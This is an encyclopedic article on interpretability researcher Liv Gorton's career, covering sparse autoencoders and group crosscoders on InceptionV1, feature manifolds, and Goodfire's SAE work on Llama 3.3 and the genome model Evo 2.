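# Liv Gorton: career and interpretability research

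## Career record and the ideas behind the research

Liv Gorton is a researcher in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by finding what its internal parts represent and compute. Their main public work dates from June 2024 to August 2025. Gorton first wrote two single-author papers on InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. They then worked on studies of language and genome models at the company Goodfire, and later wrote a paper with Owen Lewis on why tiny changes to an input can cause a network to make mistakes. By June 2026 Gorton was working at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

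### Employment

Gorton listed their affiliation as Cellware Labs in San Francisco on *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (June 2024) and thanked "my co-founder, Shae McLaughlin" in the acknowledgements. They also published the paper at a workshop of that year's International Conference on Machine Learning. On *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (October 2024), they listed themselves as "Independent". The change in affiliation does not establish whether Cellware had closed. Gorton does not say in either paper where they studied, what Cellware Labs did or what first drew them to interpretability.

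They next worked at Goodfire, an interpretability company. Eric Ho, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath founded it in June 2024, according to Contrary Research, an investor's research publication. Goodfire says its goal is AI that people can understand, debug and shape like software, and in *Our Series B* it names Arc Institute, Mayo Clinic and Microsoft among its partners.

Gorton was not among the four people credited as authors on a Goodfire post of 25 September 2024 about the language model Llama 3, but was one of five credited on *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, which Goodfire published on 23 December. If "Independent" was still accurate in October, they joined Goodfire between that month and 23 December. They later described the job as "founding research scientist", which presumably means an early member of the research staff, since three other people founded the company.

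Several joint publications followed. Goodfire listed Gorton as an author on its January 2025 release of interpretability tools for two Llama models. The reference list of Goodfire's *Painting With Concepts* also credits them on two other works from 2025, a seven-author study of Evo 2, Arc Institute's genome model, and a nine-author study of a reasoning model. Such long author lists are weak evidence of what one person contributed, so the two 2024 papers and the one with Lewis are better guides to Gorton's own ideas.

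That paper, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), is also the last document that shows Gorton at Goodfire, in August 2025. In June 2026, a copy of their X profile on the site Digg listed Anthropic as their employer and Goodfire as a former one. Gorton therefore moved at some point in those ten months or so, and the evidence for the new job is their own profile.

Gorton is not an author of three interpretability papers that Anthropic researchers published in mid-2026. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) presents a tool for inspecting attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a way to turn a model's internal state into written explanations. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global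 Workspace in Language Models*, published in July, concerns the representations that Claude can report on, and Liang (2026) reproduces its author list in a set of slides. Research can take many months to publish, so these author lists are weak evidence about Gorton's work at Anthropic.

Three other researchers recur in Gorton's record. Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, co-authored the Llama, Evo 2 and reasoning-model work with Gorton. In *Thomas McGrath*, a profile for the research training programme MATS, McGrath reports working at DeepMind from 2019 to late 2023, partly on the interpretability of language models and of the game-playing system AlphaZero. Owen Lewis, also at Goodfire, worked on the reasoning-model study and then on the paper on adversarial examples. Chris Olah was never a co-author, but Gorton thanks Olah for discussions and feedback in both 2024 papers. Olah had co-written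 the InceptionV1 studies those papers build on, and later led a team at Anthropic that extended the same approach to language models.

### Neurons, features and superposition

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, and each number belongs to one unit, or neuron. A convolutional network such as InceptionV1 applies the same units at every position in the image, so "neuron" there means one channel, which has a value at each point of a grid.

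With two neurons, a layer's activations are a point on a plane; with several hundred, they are a point in a space of several hundred dimensions. Researchers usually assume that the network represents a property of the input, a feature, as a direction in this space. Gorton and Lewis write the assumption as

$$h = \sum_i a_i \vec{f}_i + \vec{b}$$

where $h$ is the list of activations, $\vec{f}_i$ is the direction for feature $i$, $a_i$ is how strongly that feature is present, and $\vec{b}$ is a fixed offset. They add that a feature might need more than one dimension, which the formula leaves out.

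The dot product of a layer's activations with a feature's direction measures that feature. The measurement is exact when all the feature directions are at right angles to each other, but a layer with $n$ neurons has room for only $n$ such directions. The superposition hypothesis is that networks represent more than $n$ features by giving them overlapping directions.

A made-up layer with two neurons and three features can show the consequences. The direction for a curve is (1, 0), the direction for fur is (0, 1), and the direction for a colour contrast is (0.71, 0.71), halfway between them. Each direction has length 1. The offset is zero, and each feature has strength 1 when present.

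| Present in the image | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Curve reading | Fur reading | Contrast reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Fur | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Colour contrast | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Curve and fur | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |

Neuron 1 responds to both curves and colour contrasts, which are unrelated. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and a neuron that responds to only one thing monosemantic. Neither neuron here is monosemantic. Someone who studied the layer one neuron at a time would get two muddled descriptions and could miss colour contrast as a separate feature, because neither neuron represents it alone.

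The table also shows interference, the unwanted effect of one feature on the reading of another. A curve alone produces a contrast reading of 0.71 even though the image contains no contrast. In general, feature $i$ at strength $a_i$ adds $a_i \langle \vec{f}_i, \vec{f}_j \rangle$ to the reading of feature $j$, where the angle brackets stand for the dot product. A network can suppress much of this interference with a negative bias. If it subtracts 0.71 from every reading and sets negative results to zero, each feature on its own reads 0.29 and the other two read zero.

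The correction fails when curve and fur appear together. The contrast reading is then 1.41 − 0.71, or about 0.7, more than twice what a real colour contrast would give. If each feature turns up independently in one image in a hundred, curve and fur coincide in only one image in ten thousand, so the layer can represent a third feature and rarely make this mistake. The hypothesis therefore requires features to be sparse, meaning absent from most inputs. Compressed sensing, the branch of mathematics behind the idea, shows that many sparse quantities can fit into far fewer dimensions and still be recoverable with high probability. Gorton and Lewis stress that this guarantee covers random combinations of features but not combinations an adversary picks to cause the mistake, and their 2025 paper starts from that limitation.

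### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions that no single neuron marks, a researcher needs some way to find them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. Gorton writes the approximation as

$$x \simeq b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where $x$ is the list of activations, $d_i$ is a direction in the dictionary and $f_i(x)$ is how active that entry is.

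An encoder computes the $f_i(x)$ by multiplying the activations by learned weights, adding a bias and setting negative results to zero. A decoder then multiplies each direction by its $f_i(x)$ and adds up the results. Training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt activations plus an L1 penalty, which is the sum of the entries' activity multiplied by a coefficient, $\lambda$. The penalty keeps most entries at zero for any one input. In the penalty, Gorton scales each entry's activity by the length of its direction. Without a rule like this, the SAE could reduce the penalty by pairing tiny activities with very long directions.

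In the two-neuron layer, an image with a colour contrast gives the point (0.71, 0.71). A dictionary with only the curve and fur directions could rebuild this point exactly, using 0.71 of each, with a penalty of 1.41λ. With a third entry along the contrast direction, it could do so with a penalty of only λ. Over many images, training favours the larger dictionary, so the contrast feature gets its own entry even though neither neuron corresponds to it.

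The same arithmetic can favour the wrong description. For an image with both a curve and fur, which gives (1, 1), the penalty is 2λ if the SAE describes it as curve plus fur but only 1.41λ if it describes it as a strong colour contrast, which the image does not contain. An SAE is trained to give a sparse description of the activations, so its features match the network's only to the extent that the network's features occur sparsely. The researcher also has to choose the dictionary size and λ, and neither has an obviously right value. An SAE feature is therefore a hypothesis about the network that researchers need to check against images.

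### Why the Circuits project stalled

For their first papers, Gorton chose InceptionV1, a network that already had a long history in interpretability research. Cammarata, Olah and colleagues had studied it in the Circuits thread, a series of articles in the online journal *Distill*. The series is dated 10 March 2020 in RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an automated copy of Anthropic's publication feed. Gorton calls it the original project of mechanistic interpretability. It aimed to reverse-engineer InceptionV1 by working out what each neuron detects, then reading the weights between neurons as a circuit that builds complicated detectors out of simple ones.

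This went well in the early layers. The Circuits researchers described families of neurons that detect the same pattern at different angles, the best studied being curve detectors. As a curve rotates, activation passes from one neuron in the family to the next, though nobody designed the network to do this. Olah and colleagues catalogued the neurons in the first five layers and sorted most of them into such families.

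But the method assumed that each neuron has one meaning, and many have several. Olah and colleagues could not categorise neuron 44 in the layer conv2d1, for example, and to Gorton it looked "quite polysemantic". Polysemantic neurons also make the neurons they feed into harder to interpret. Suppose that a neuron in the next layer has strong positive weights from both neurons in the two-neuron layer described above. It could detect either furry curves or colour contrast, and the weights alone are not enough to tell which. If each of three neurons in a circuit has two possible meanings, the circuit has eight possible readings, and real circuits in InceptionV1 involve many more neurons. Gorton describes polysemantic neurons as a roadblock for circuit analysis, and notes that researchers recognised the problem at the time.

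Elhage and colleagues developed superposition as an explanation for polysemantic neurons in *Toy Models of Superposition*, which RSS Parrot dates to September 2022, using networks small enough that the true features are known. If they were right, a network with more features than neurons should have polysemantic neurons, and studying single neurons for longer would not get rid of them. *A Technical Primer on Mechanistic Interpretability* distinguishes between extracting the features from the compressed representation and designing networks with less need to compress. Anthropic had tried something close to the second approach in June 2022, with an activation function that raised the share of neurons corresponding to recognisable concepts. But a new design doesn't help researchers understand an existing network such as InceptionV1, which was trained in 2014, so they have to extract its features.

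The method for doing this came from work on language models. The underlying technique, dictionary learning, is older and has roots in the study of vision. Gorton cites a 1997 paper in which Olshausen and Field proposed it as a strategy used by the brain's visual cortex. In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues and a separate team at Anthropic used SAEs to extract interpretable features from language models. The Anthropic team began with a one-layer model. On 21 May 2024, Anthropic reported that the method also worked on Claude 3 Sonnet, a full commercial model.

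Gorton's first paper appeared the following month. In it they present SAEs as a chance to return to the original project with new tools, and they begin with the curve detectors, the neurons the Circuits researchers had understood best.

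## Sparse autoencoders and group crosscoders on InceptionV1, 2024

### Training SAEs on an image classifier

Gorton trained SAEs on the five layers of InceptionV1 that the Circuits researchers had catalogued neuron by neuron. In order from the input, these are conv2d0, conv2d1, conv2d2, mixed3a and mixed3b. The SAE for conv2d0 had twice as many dictionary entries as the layer had neurons. The ratio was four for conv2d1 and conv2d2, and eight for mixed3a and mixed3b. Gorton labels neurons with an n, as in mixed3b/n/359, and SAE features with an f, as in mixed3b/f/95.

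In the SAE formula, $x \simeq b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$, $x$ is the list of channel values at one position in the image. In mixed3b these positions form a 28 × 28 grid, according to an architecture table in *Going deeper in the automated identification of Herbarium specimens*, a paper on plant identification. Each image therefore supplies 784 possible training examples. Gorton took 10 per image from ImageNet, the photo collection used to train InceptionV1. They shuffled these activations and went through them about 500 times, for a total of 5 billion training examples.

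Most positions in a photograph show background and produce small activations. To save computing power, Gorton sampled positions for the training set with probability proportional to the size of their activations. This skews the sample, so features that mostly activate weakly are underrepresented.

Gorton's other choice was to train on only one branch per layer, the 3×3 branch of mixed3a and the 5×5 branch of mixed3b. InceptionV1's "mixed" layers run convolutions of several sizes in parallel branches and join their outputs. Gorton reasoned that with so little space in each layer, a feature would probably sit in the branch with the most useful filter size. There was already some evidence of this for curves, because the Circuits researchers had found most of mixed3b's curve detectors in its 5×5 branch.

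Gorton worked out what a feature responds to mainly by looking at images that activate it. Looking at only the strongest examples can mislead, because a curve detector whose top images are mostly clocks looks like a clock detector. Gorton therefore divided each feature's range of activation into ten equal intervals and drew random images from each. They also used feature visualisation, which generates an image that activates the feature strongly. While doing this, they found that the copy of InceptionV1 in Lucent, the software library they used, had small differences in its normalisation layers that significantly changed the network's behaviour. Gorton corrected these so that the SAE features and the older neuron catalogue described the same network.

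### New features and missing curve detectors

The paper claims that SAEs find interpretable features that no individual neuron shows, including curve detectors for orientations that the known curve detector neurons miss. It also claims that SAEs split some polysemantic neurons into features with a single meaning.

For the first claim, Gorton presents one feature from each layer. The feature conv2d1/f/196 detects a gradient in brightness. The neuron most involved in representing it is the uncategorised conv2d1/n/44, which the SAE breaks down into brightness gradients at various angles, colour contrast and some more complex texture detectors. The change is subtler in mixed3b, where the neuron mixed3b/n/376 responds to boundaries, with a preference for fur on one side. The SAE separates this into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one at the same angle. A researcher who looked only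 at the neuron might reasonably have called it a fur-boundary detector and missed the general feature.

Curve detectors allowed a more systematic test. Mixed3b has ten well-studied curve neurons, which together cover most orientations, with two large gaps and some smaller ones. Gorton drew artificial curves at many orientations and radii, as the Circuits researchers had done, and measured how strongly each neuron and each SAE feature responded. The responses were reported in standard deviations, which shows how unusual each one is compared with responses to ordinary images.

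Some of the SAE's curve features closely matched known neurons, while others responded most strongly to orientations in the gaps between the curve neurons. This is the best-supported of the three claims because the orientation of a drawn curve is known exactly and the result does not depend on anyone's interpretation of photographs. It shows that the layer's activations carry the missing orientations, but not that later layers use them.

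### The double curve neuron

Mixed3b also contains "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves at two very different orientations. The Circuits researchers had already suspected that these neurons were one cause of the gaps, since a missing orientation could be present in the layer but share a neuron with another one.

Gorton examined one of these, mixed3b/n/359. The three SAE features with the strongest weights to it were a detector for a curve on the left, a detector for a curve on the right, and another double curve detector. Superposition predicts the first two. The third looked like a failure of the SAE to fully separate the two curves. Gorton tested this by training two more SAEs with larger sparsity penalties. As the penalty increased, the double curve feature's maximum activation fell and the two single curve features' maximum activations rose.

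A made-up layer with three neurons shows why this could happen. Suppose a left curve gives (0.71, 0.71, 0) and a right curve gives (0.71, 0, 0.71), so the first neuron responds to both. An SAE with one entry for each curve can describe a left curve with a penalty of λ. An SAE with one entry for each neuron can describe it equally well, but it needs two entries at 0.71 each, for a penalty of 1.41λ. The first neuron's entry is then a double curve feature. When λ is small, the difference of 0.41λ hardly matters, and training may leave the double curve feature in place. A larger λ increases the extra penalty for using that feature.

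If the two curves usually appeared together, a stronger penalty would have favoured the double curve feature, as in the earlier example of curve and fur. That feature declined instead, which suggests that the two curves mostly occur apart and that mixed3b/n/359 combines two features. This evidence comes from only one neuron and three SAEs, and maximum activation measures only a feature's strongest response.

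Gorton calls the paper "a very early report". They believe its examples reflect a general trend but do not try to defend that claim systematically.

### Branches and later layers

In an appendix to a revised version of the paper, Gorton corrects an earlier assumption, reporting that many features spread across branches. The appendix includes preliminary results for the later layers mixed4e and mixed5b. An SAE trained on a single branch can miss such a feature or give a misleading description of it, because the training data leaves out some of the neurons needed to interpret it. By October 2024, Gorton was using an SAE trained on all of mixed3b for comparison.

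Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, studied branch specialization in the five layers from mixed4a to mixed4e. Following Gorton's correction, Bozoukov trained each SAE on a whole layer and then measured how much of each feature lay in each branch. The SAEs keep the 32 largest entries for each input and set the others to zero, which fixes the number of active features without a sparsity penalty. Bozoukov also used the same weights for the encoder and decoder to reduce the number of "dead" features, which almost never activate.

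Bozoukov found that features for similar subjects concentrate in the same branch. In mixed4b and mixed4c, the 5×5 branch tends to contain features for animals in particular positions or facing a particular way. In mixed4d and mixed4e, it tends to contain features for particular species. Colour features in mixed4d are mostly in the 1×1 branch. Bozoukov also traced a circuit in which features for left-facing and right-facing animals in mixed4b feed a feature for animal faces in mixed4c. That feature then feeds features for white fur and dogs' legs in mixed4d.

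However, the concentration is only partial. Bozoukov counts the mixed4c feature as specialised with about 40% of its norm in the 5×5 branch. A feature can therefore be specialised by this standard and still be spread over several branches, which fits Gorton's correction better than their first assumption. Bozoukov also gives examples rather than a full catalogue.

Gorton trained SAEs on all of InceptionV1's layers and in 2024 wrote a blog post on mixed5b, a layer at the far end of the network, titled *Interpretable features and circuits in InceptionV1's mixed5b*. Neurons this late are a harder test than curve detectors because so many are polysemantic that the Circuits researchers had made little progress there. Bozoukov credits the post with extracting interpretable features from mixed5b's polysemantic neurons and finding a circuit that connects mixed5a to mixed5b.

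SAE features make such circuits possible because a connection between two directions is as easy to calculate as one between two neurons. If $W$ holds the weights between two layers, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are directions in the first and second layer, the connection has strength $n_1 W n_2^T$. The connection has a single meaning when each direction does. The mixed5b post, which Gorton called a preliminary exploration, suggests that the method can work late in the network.

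### A continuous family of curves

The curve results also raise the question of how many curve detectors mixed3b has. A curve's orientation changes smoothly and returns to its starting point after a full turn. If the network's activations change smoothly with it, they trace a closed loop in activation space, a kind of smooth shape called a manifold. In 2024 Gorton posted evidence on X that the curve features form a manifold, and mentioned the observation in one sentence of the group crosscoder paper.

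If that is right, the number of curve features may depend on the SAE as much as on the network. The simplest case is a circle of radius 1 in two dimensions. An SAE with four directions at right angles can reconstruct every point on it exactly. The penalty is λ for a point on one of the directions and 1.41λ for a point halfway between two neighboring ones. With eight evenly spaced directions the largest penalty is 1.08λ, and with 24 it is 1.01λ. Adding directions lowers the penalty slightly even though the circle stays the same.

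In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained small SAEs on such a circle and found this behaviour, which they call tiling. They were concerned that a large SAE could use its entries to tile common manifolds more and more finely and never learn the rarer features.

They modelled this as a problem of dividing $N$ entries among many features. The $i$-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss on a feature given $n$ entries falls as $n^{-\beta}$. When $\beta$ is small, extra entries keep reducing the loss, but slowly. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features the SAE finds grows in proportion to $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, it grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$, and the share of entries that find a new feature shrinks towards zero. In one simulation,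 a single common manifold took up so many entries that an SAE with 100 million of them found only 3 million features.

It remains unsettled whether real SAEs do this. The best evidence against it, from the same paper, is that the SAEs stopped improving after about two entries per dimension when the points varied in strength as well as direction, as real features do. Michaud and colleagues also trained an SAE with 7,680 entries on mixed3b and found that a meaningful fraction of them pointed in almost the same direction as another entry. Tiling would produce this, but so would simple duplicates, which the L1 penalty does little to prevent.

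Goodfire researchers returned to the problem in 2026, mostly with language models. Goodfire's May post, *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, describes three ways an SAE can represent a manifold. In "compact capture", a small set of features acts as a coordinate system for the whole shape. In "shattering", each feature covers its own small piece. In "dilution", which lies between the two, many features partly overlap. The researchers observed dilution in real networks.

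In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, the paper behind the post, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained five types of SAE on a layer of Llama 3.1 8B and counted how many features it took to rebuild known manifolds, such as the days of the week or temperature. Accuracy kept improving as they used more features, well past the number of dimensions each manifold occupies. For calendar years, most of the SAEs had some features for the decade and others for the last digit, which activated every ten years. A researcher could not tell from any one of these features that the model places years along a smooth curve.

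A later post by Fel, Kowal and Byun, *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, applies the idea to Gorton's own example. Their method replaces the SAE's single directions with blocks of several directions that switch on together. They generated curves at different angles, as Gorton had, and found that a single block followed the angle continuously, while each neuron or SAE feature covered only part of the range of angles.

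The later work changes the interpretation of the curve detector paper more than its findings. The known neurons leave gaps that the SAE features fill. But "missing curve detectors" suggests a fixed set of detectors, some not yet found, while the later work points to one continuous representation that an SAE can divide in many ways. Fel and colleagues were also presenting their own alternative to SAEs, so an independent comparison on InceptionV1 would be useful.

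### Group crosscoders

The method in Gorton's second paper identifies during training which features are rotated versions of each other. An ordinary SAE does not show this, so a researcher has to work it out afterwards, as the Circuits researchers did when they sorted neurons into families by hand.

Gorton's group crosscoders build on the crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2024. A crosscoder is an SAE that reconstructs activations from several layers, or several models, with one shared dictionary. Each dictionary entry has a direction in every layer, so researchers can see how the same feature appears in all of them. Gorton used activations from transformed copies of an image instead of activations from different layers.

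The transformations form a group, which means that any two of them in succession equal another member of the set, and that each can be undone. Gorton used the dihedral group of order 32. It consists of 16 rotations, in steps of 22.5 degrees, and a reflected version of each. For an image $I$ and a layer with activations $a(I)$, the group crosscoder has to rebuild

$$x = [\,a(gI) : g \in G\,]$$

which is the layer's activations for all 32 copies, placed end to end. Mixed3b has 480 channels, so $x$ has 32 × 480 = 15,360 entries. The activations come from one position at a time, and Gorton tracks where that position lands in each copy. They sampled 10 positions per image from inside a circle, because a rotation can push the corners of a square image out of view.

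The encoder receives only $x_0$, the 480 activations for the original image:

$$f(x_0) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x_0 + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f(x_0) + b_d$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. The decoder turns the active features into a prediction, $\hat{x}$, for all 32 copies. Training minimises the average over the data of

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i(x_0)|\, \lVert W_{d,i} \rVert_2$$

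where $W_{d,i}$ is the direction of entry $i$ in the decoder. Apart from the longer target, this is the same loss as for the earlier SAEs. Because the encoder needs only the original, Gorton could also make feature visualisations without processing 32 copies at every step.

To predict well, each entry has to contain the network's response to its pattern at every angle. The table shows the result for a simplified group with four quarter turns. U stands for the layer's activations when a curve opens upwards, and L, D and R for its activations when the curve opens left, down and right. H and V stand for its activations for a horizontal and a vertical line.

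| Dictionary entry | Original | Turned 90° | Turned 180° | Turned 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve opening upwards | U | L | D | R |
| Curve opening left | L | D | R | U |
| Horizontal line | H | V | H | V |

The two curve entries disagree in every column, so a direct comparison would treat them as unrelated. If the first row moves one place to the left, with U going to the end, they become identical. Gorton therefore defines the similarity of entries $i$ and $j$ as the best match over all such rearrangements:

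$$S_{ij} = \max_{g \in G} \cos(\mathbf{f}_i, g(\mathbf{f}_j))$$

Here $\mathbf{f}_i$ is the entry's full vector of 32 blocks, and cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction. A rotation shifts the blocks in a circle. A reflection swaps the rotated half of the vector with the reflected half and reverses the order of the reflected copies, because a mirror image rotates in the opposite direction.

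Gorton used this measure to group the features of mixed3b and plotted them with UMAP, which maps high-dimensional data onto a plane while trying to keep similar items close together. The plot shows separate clusters that largely correspond to the families in the Circuits catalogue. One cluster, of divots and corners, runs from angular shapes to curved ones. The families are less distinct in a similar plot for an ordinary SAE on mixed3b, and Gorton also describes the families in mixed5b as fuzzy.

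The evidence for cleaner families is largely visual. UMAP can exaggerate the gaps between groups, and Gorton gives no numerical score for how well the clusters match the catalogue. The two mixed3b plots also use different similarity measures. For the group crosscoder, Gorton compared features at their best-matching rotation or reflection. For the SAE, they used plain cosine similarity, which separates curves at different angles even when they belong to one family. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the measure rather than the new training method. In an appendix, Gorton describes an earlier approach in which they recorded an ordinary SAE's feature activations on all the transformed images and rearranged those activations. This would have allowed a fairer comparison, but they left out the results, explaining that the long vectors it produces are difficult to analyse.

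The analysis of single features depends much less on a plot's appearance. Gorton split an entry's vector into its 32 blocks and compared every block with every other. For a curve detector, the blocks for the rotated copies match again only after 360 degrees. For a line detector, feature 295, they also match after 180 degrees, because a line turned upside down is the same line. The bottom row of the table has the same pattern, with H and V repeating after two quarter turns. A researcher can therefore determine a feature's symmetry from its dictionary vector without drawing test images.

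Fel and colleagues later found both periods within InceptionV1's representation of curves. One component of their block peaks once per full rotation, so it distinguishes a curve from its upside-down version. Another peaks twice, at 0 and 180 degrees, and responds equally to both. The two behave like $\cos\theta$ and $\cos 2\theta$, the first two terms of a Fourier series, and the block also contains higher terms. The second term explains why some families of curve neurons repeat every 180 degrees instead of every 360, which the Circuits researchers noticed in 2020.

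## Language and genome models at Goodfire, 2024 to 2025

At Goodfire, Gorton joined a team that was applying SAEs to much larger networks than InceptionV1. All of Gorton's results from this period were joint work. The clearest account of their contribution is in the paper on the genome model Evo 2, which credits Gorton and Tom McGrath with implementing and training the SAEs.

### A map of Llama's features

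In *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, McGrath, Balsam and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE on an intermediate layer of Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta language model with 70 billion parameters whose weights anyone can download. Gorton is the third of nine authors on that paper and the third of six on Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*, published on 10 January 2025. The release included SAEs for layer 50 of the large model and layer 19 of the small one. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer produces activations for every token. The SAEs typically had 121 active features per token for the large model and 91 for the small one.

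The training data came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations between people and chatbots. McGrath and colleagues were surprised by how many concepts the SAE learned from chat alone. It also learned some they did not want to offer the public, mostly related to graphic descriptions of crimes. They removed about 30% of the features for the 8B model and 3.5% for the 70B model, counting both dead and harmful features.

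The team used automated interpretability because there were too many features to label by hand. In this method, a language model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a short description of what they have in common. This label is a guess from examples, and a bad label matters because people use the labels to choose which features to change.

The team mapped the features with UMAP, as Gorton had done for mixed3b. Features for biomedical knowledge, physics, programming, and the sounds and spelling of words each formed a cluster. Features in another cluster seemed to make fine distinctions between types of behaviour, but the team had not checked whether they had different effects on the model.

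Many of the features that sat far from the rest of the map responded to formatting tokens or to text that recurs in every chat, such as the model's knowledge cutoff date. McGrath and colleagues suggest that formatting tokens may stand apart because their activations are unusually large, or that the SAE and the model may have memorised the frequently repeated text. In either case, a feature's distance from the others would not necessarily reflect its meaning.

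### Steering

Researchers can also use an SAE to steer a model, which means changing its behavior by adjusting a feature's activity. The SAE formula multiplies each direction $d_i$ by its activity $f_i$, so raising $f_i$ by $\Delta$ adds $\Delta d_i$ to the rebuilt activations. The later layers then continue from the altered values. If the feature really represents pirate speech, the model should start to talk like a pirate.

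McGrath and colleagues tried this while asking Llama 3.3 70B about the Andromeda Galaxy. They reported these effects at different steering strengths:

| Strength | Style | Facts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | A few elements of pirate speech | No errors described |
| 0.6 | Full pirate speech | Mostly correct, but the galaxy's size is wrong |
| 1.0 | Full pirate speech | Many errors, with some quantities in nautical units such as knots |
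| 1.4 | Still rated highly as pirate speech | Every factual claim is wrong |

The style changed fully at a strength of about 0.5, so the model sounded like a pirate and still got most of its facts right only within a narrow range of strengths. The team did not know why steering damaged factual recall, but interference is one possible cause. In the two-neuron layer described earlier, adding one unit of the colour contrast direction also raises the curve and fur readings by 0.71 each. Steering Llama strongly along one direction could disturb many other features in the same way, but this experiment does not test that explanation.

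The example also showed a weakness in the scoring. The team had Anthropic's Claude rate each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and pirate style, but not for accuracy, so an answer with no correct facts still received a high score. For the January release, Goodfire used a similar method with more behaviours, including melancholy and anxiety, and a wider range of prompts. The announcement did not include the scores.

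McGrath and colleagues also found that one SAE may not suit every purpose. In their experience, steering works better with smaller, sparser SAEs near the middle of a model. They expected larger SAEs nearer the beginning or end to be better for classification, which uses features to detect something in the input. They suggested that crosscoders might help by covering all the layers at once, and cited Gorton's group crosscoder paper as an example. They acknowledged that their SAEs captured only a fraction of the model's computation.

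Other researchers could use the SAEs without Goodfire's own tools. Neuronpedia, a public site for exploring features, later added Llama 3.3 70B with the Goodfire SAE "by popular demand".

### Matching features to biology

Users can ask Llama to sound like a pirate, but they can't give written instructions to a model that reads and writes only DNA. Steering is therefore potentially more valuable for the DNA model. Its features are also harder to interpret, because even experts struggle to read DNA directly.

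Evo 2 is a genome model trained on 9.3 trillion DNA base pairs to predict the next one in a sequence. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, including Gorton, introduced it in the February 2025 preprint *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*. Gorton trained the SAEs with McGrath and was one of ten people who searched for meaningful features. Gorton is also the first of seven authors on Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2*, a shorter account of the same work.

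The team trained the main SAE on layer 26 of the 32-layer version of Evo 2, which has 7 billion parameters. The SAE has 32,768 features, eight times the number of dimensions in the layer. It was trained on a billion activations, split evenly between prokaryotes, such as bacteria, and eukaryotes, such as animals and plants. It used a rule called BatchTopK, with $k = 64$, instead of an L1 penalty. For a batch of $B$ positions, the rule keeps the $64B$ largest feature values and sets the rest to zero. One position can therefore use more than 64 features if others use fewer, whereas every input to Bozoukov's SAEs used the same number.

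To match features to known biology, the researchers used what they call contrastive feature search. They took DNA in which the location of some structure was already known and looked for features that were more active inside it than outside. For exons, the parts of a gene that remain after the cell cuts out the introns between them, they ranked features by

$$\sum_i f_i\,(4m_i - 3)$$

where $f_i$ is the feature's activity at base $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 inside the structure and 0 outside. Activity inside the structure counts once in the feature's favour, while activity outside counts three times against it. A feature that was active everywhere would therefore score badly. The researchers made the final choice by eye from the features that ranked highly most often.

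They then applied the exon and intron features to a gene from the woolly mammoth, which was not in Evo 2's training data. The features identified the gene's structure. The African elephant, a close relative, was in Evo 2's training data, though not in the SAE's, which makes this a weaker test of generalisation.

### The prophage feature

The most closely examined feature, f/19746, responds to prophages, stretches of viral DNA that have become part of a bacterium's genome. Brixi and colleagues found it by comparing known prophages with the surrounding bacterial DNA in 100 randomly chosen genomes. In *E. coli*, the feature was active on annotated prophages, including a degraded one.

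It was also active on CRISPR spacers. These are short pieces of foreign DNA, often from viruses, that bacteria store between copies of a repeated sequence as a record of past infections. Evo 2 might simply have memorised the viral sequences, so the researchers altered different parts of the CRISPR region:

| Change to the DNA | Effect on the feature |
|---|---|
| Scramble every spacer | Same pattern of activity |
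| Replace every repeat with the same scrambled sequence | Activity disappears on the first two spacers |
| Replace every repeat with a different scrambled sequence | The pattern disappears |

The spacers' sequences made no difference, which is good evidence against memorisation. The feature depended on some sequence repeating between them. The middle row fits this explanation, since the model presumably can't identify an unfamiliar sequence as a repeat until it has occurred more than once. The feature therefore seems to respond to a typical arrangement of DNA as well as to viral DNA, so "prophage feature" is too simple a label.

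The SAE's weights are public, so outside researchers could test the feature on other genomes. Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026), in *LAMBDA*, did so with 80 bacterial genomes containing 386 verified prophages. (This is LeAnn Lindsey, not the Lindsey who worked on crosscoders at Anthropic.) They measured accuracy with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for chance:

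| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| geNomad, a conventional prophage detector | about 0.79 |
| Classifier trained on Evo 2's activations | 0.680 |
| Feature f/19746 | 0.636 |

The feature's average score is respectable for one entry in a dictionary that the SAE learned without biological labels. But while the feature picked out prophages cleanly in some genomes, it was noisy or active in the wrong places in others. Lindsey and colleagues also had to smooth and filter its activity to get this score, as they did with the classifier's predictions. For someone who only wants to find prophages, geNomad is the better tool. Brixi and colleagues had used geNomad's annotations to select the feature.

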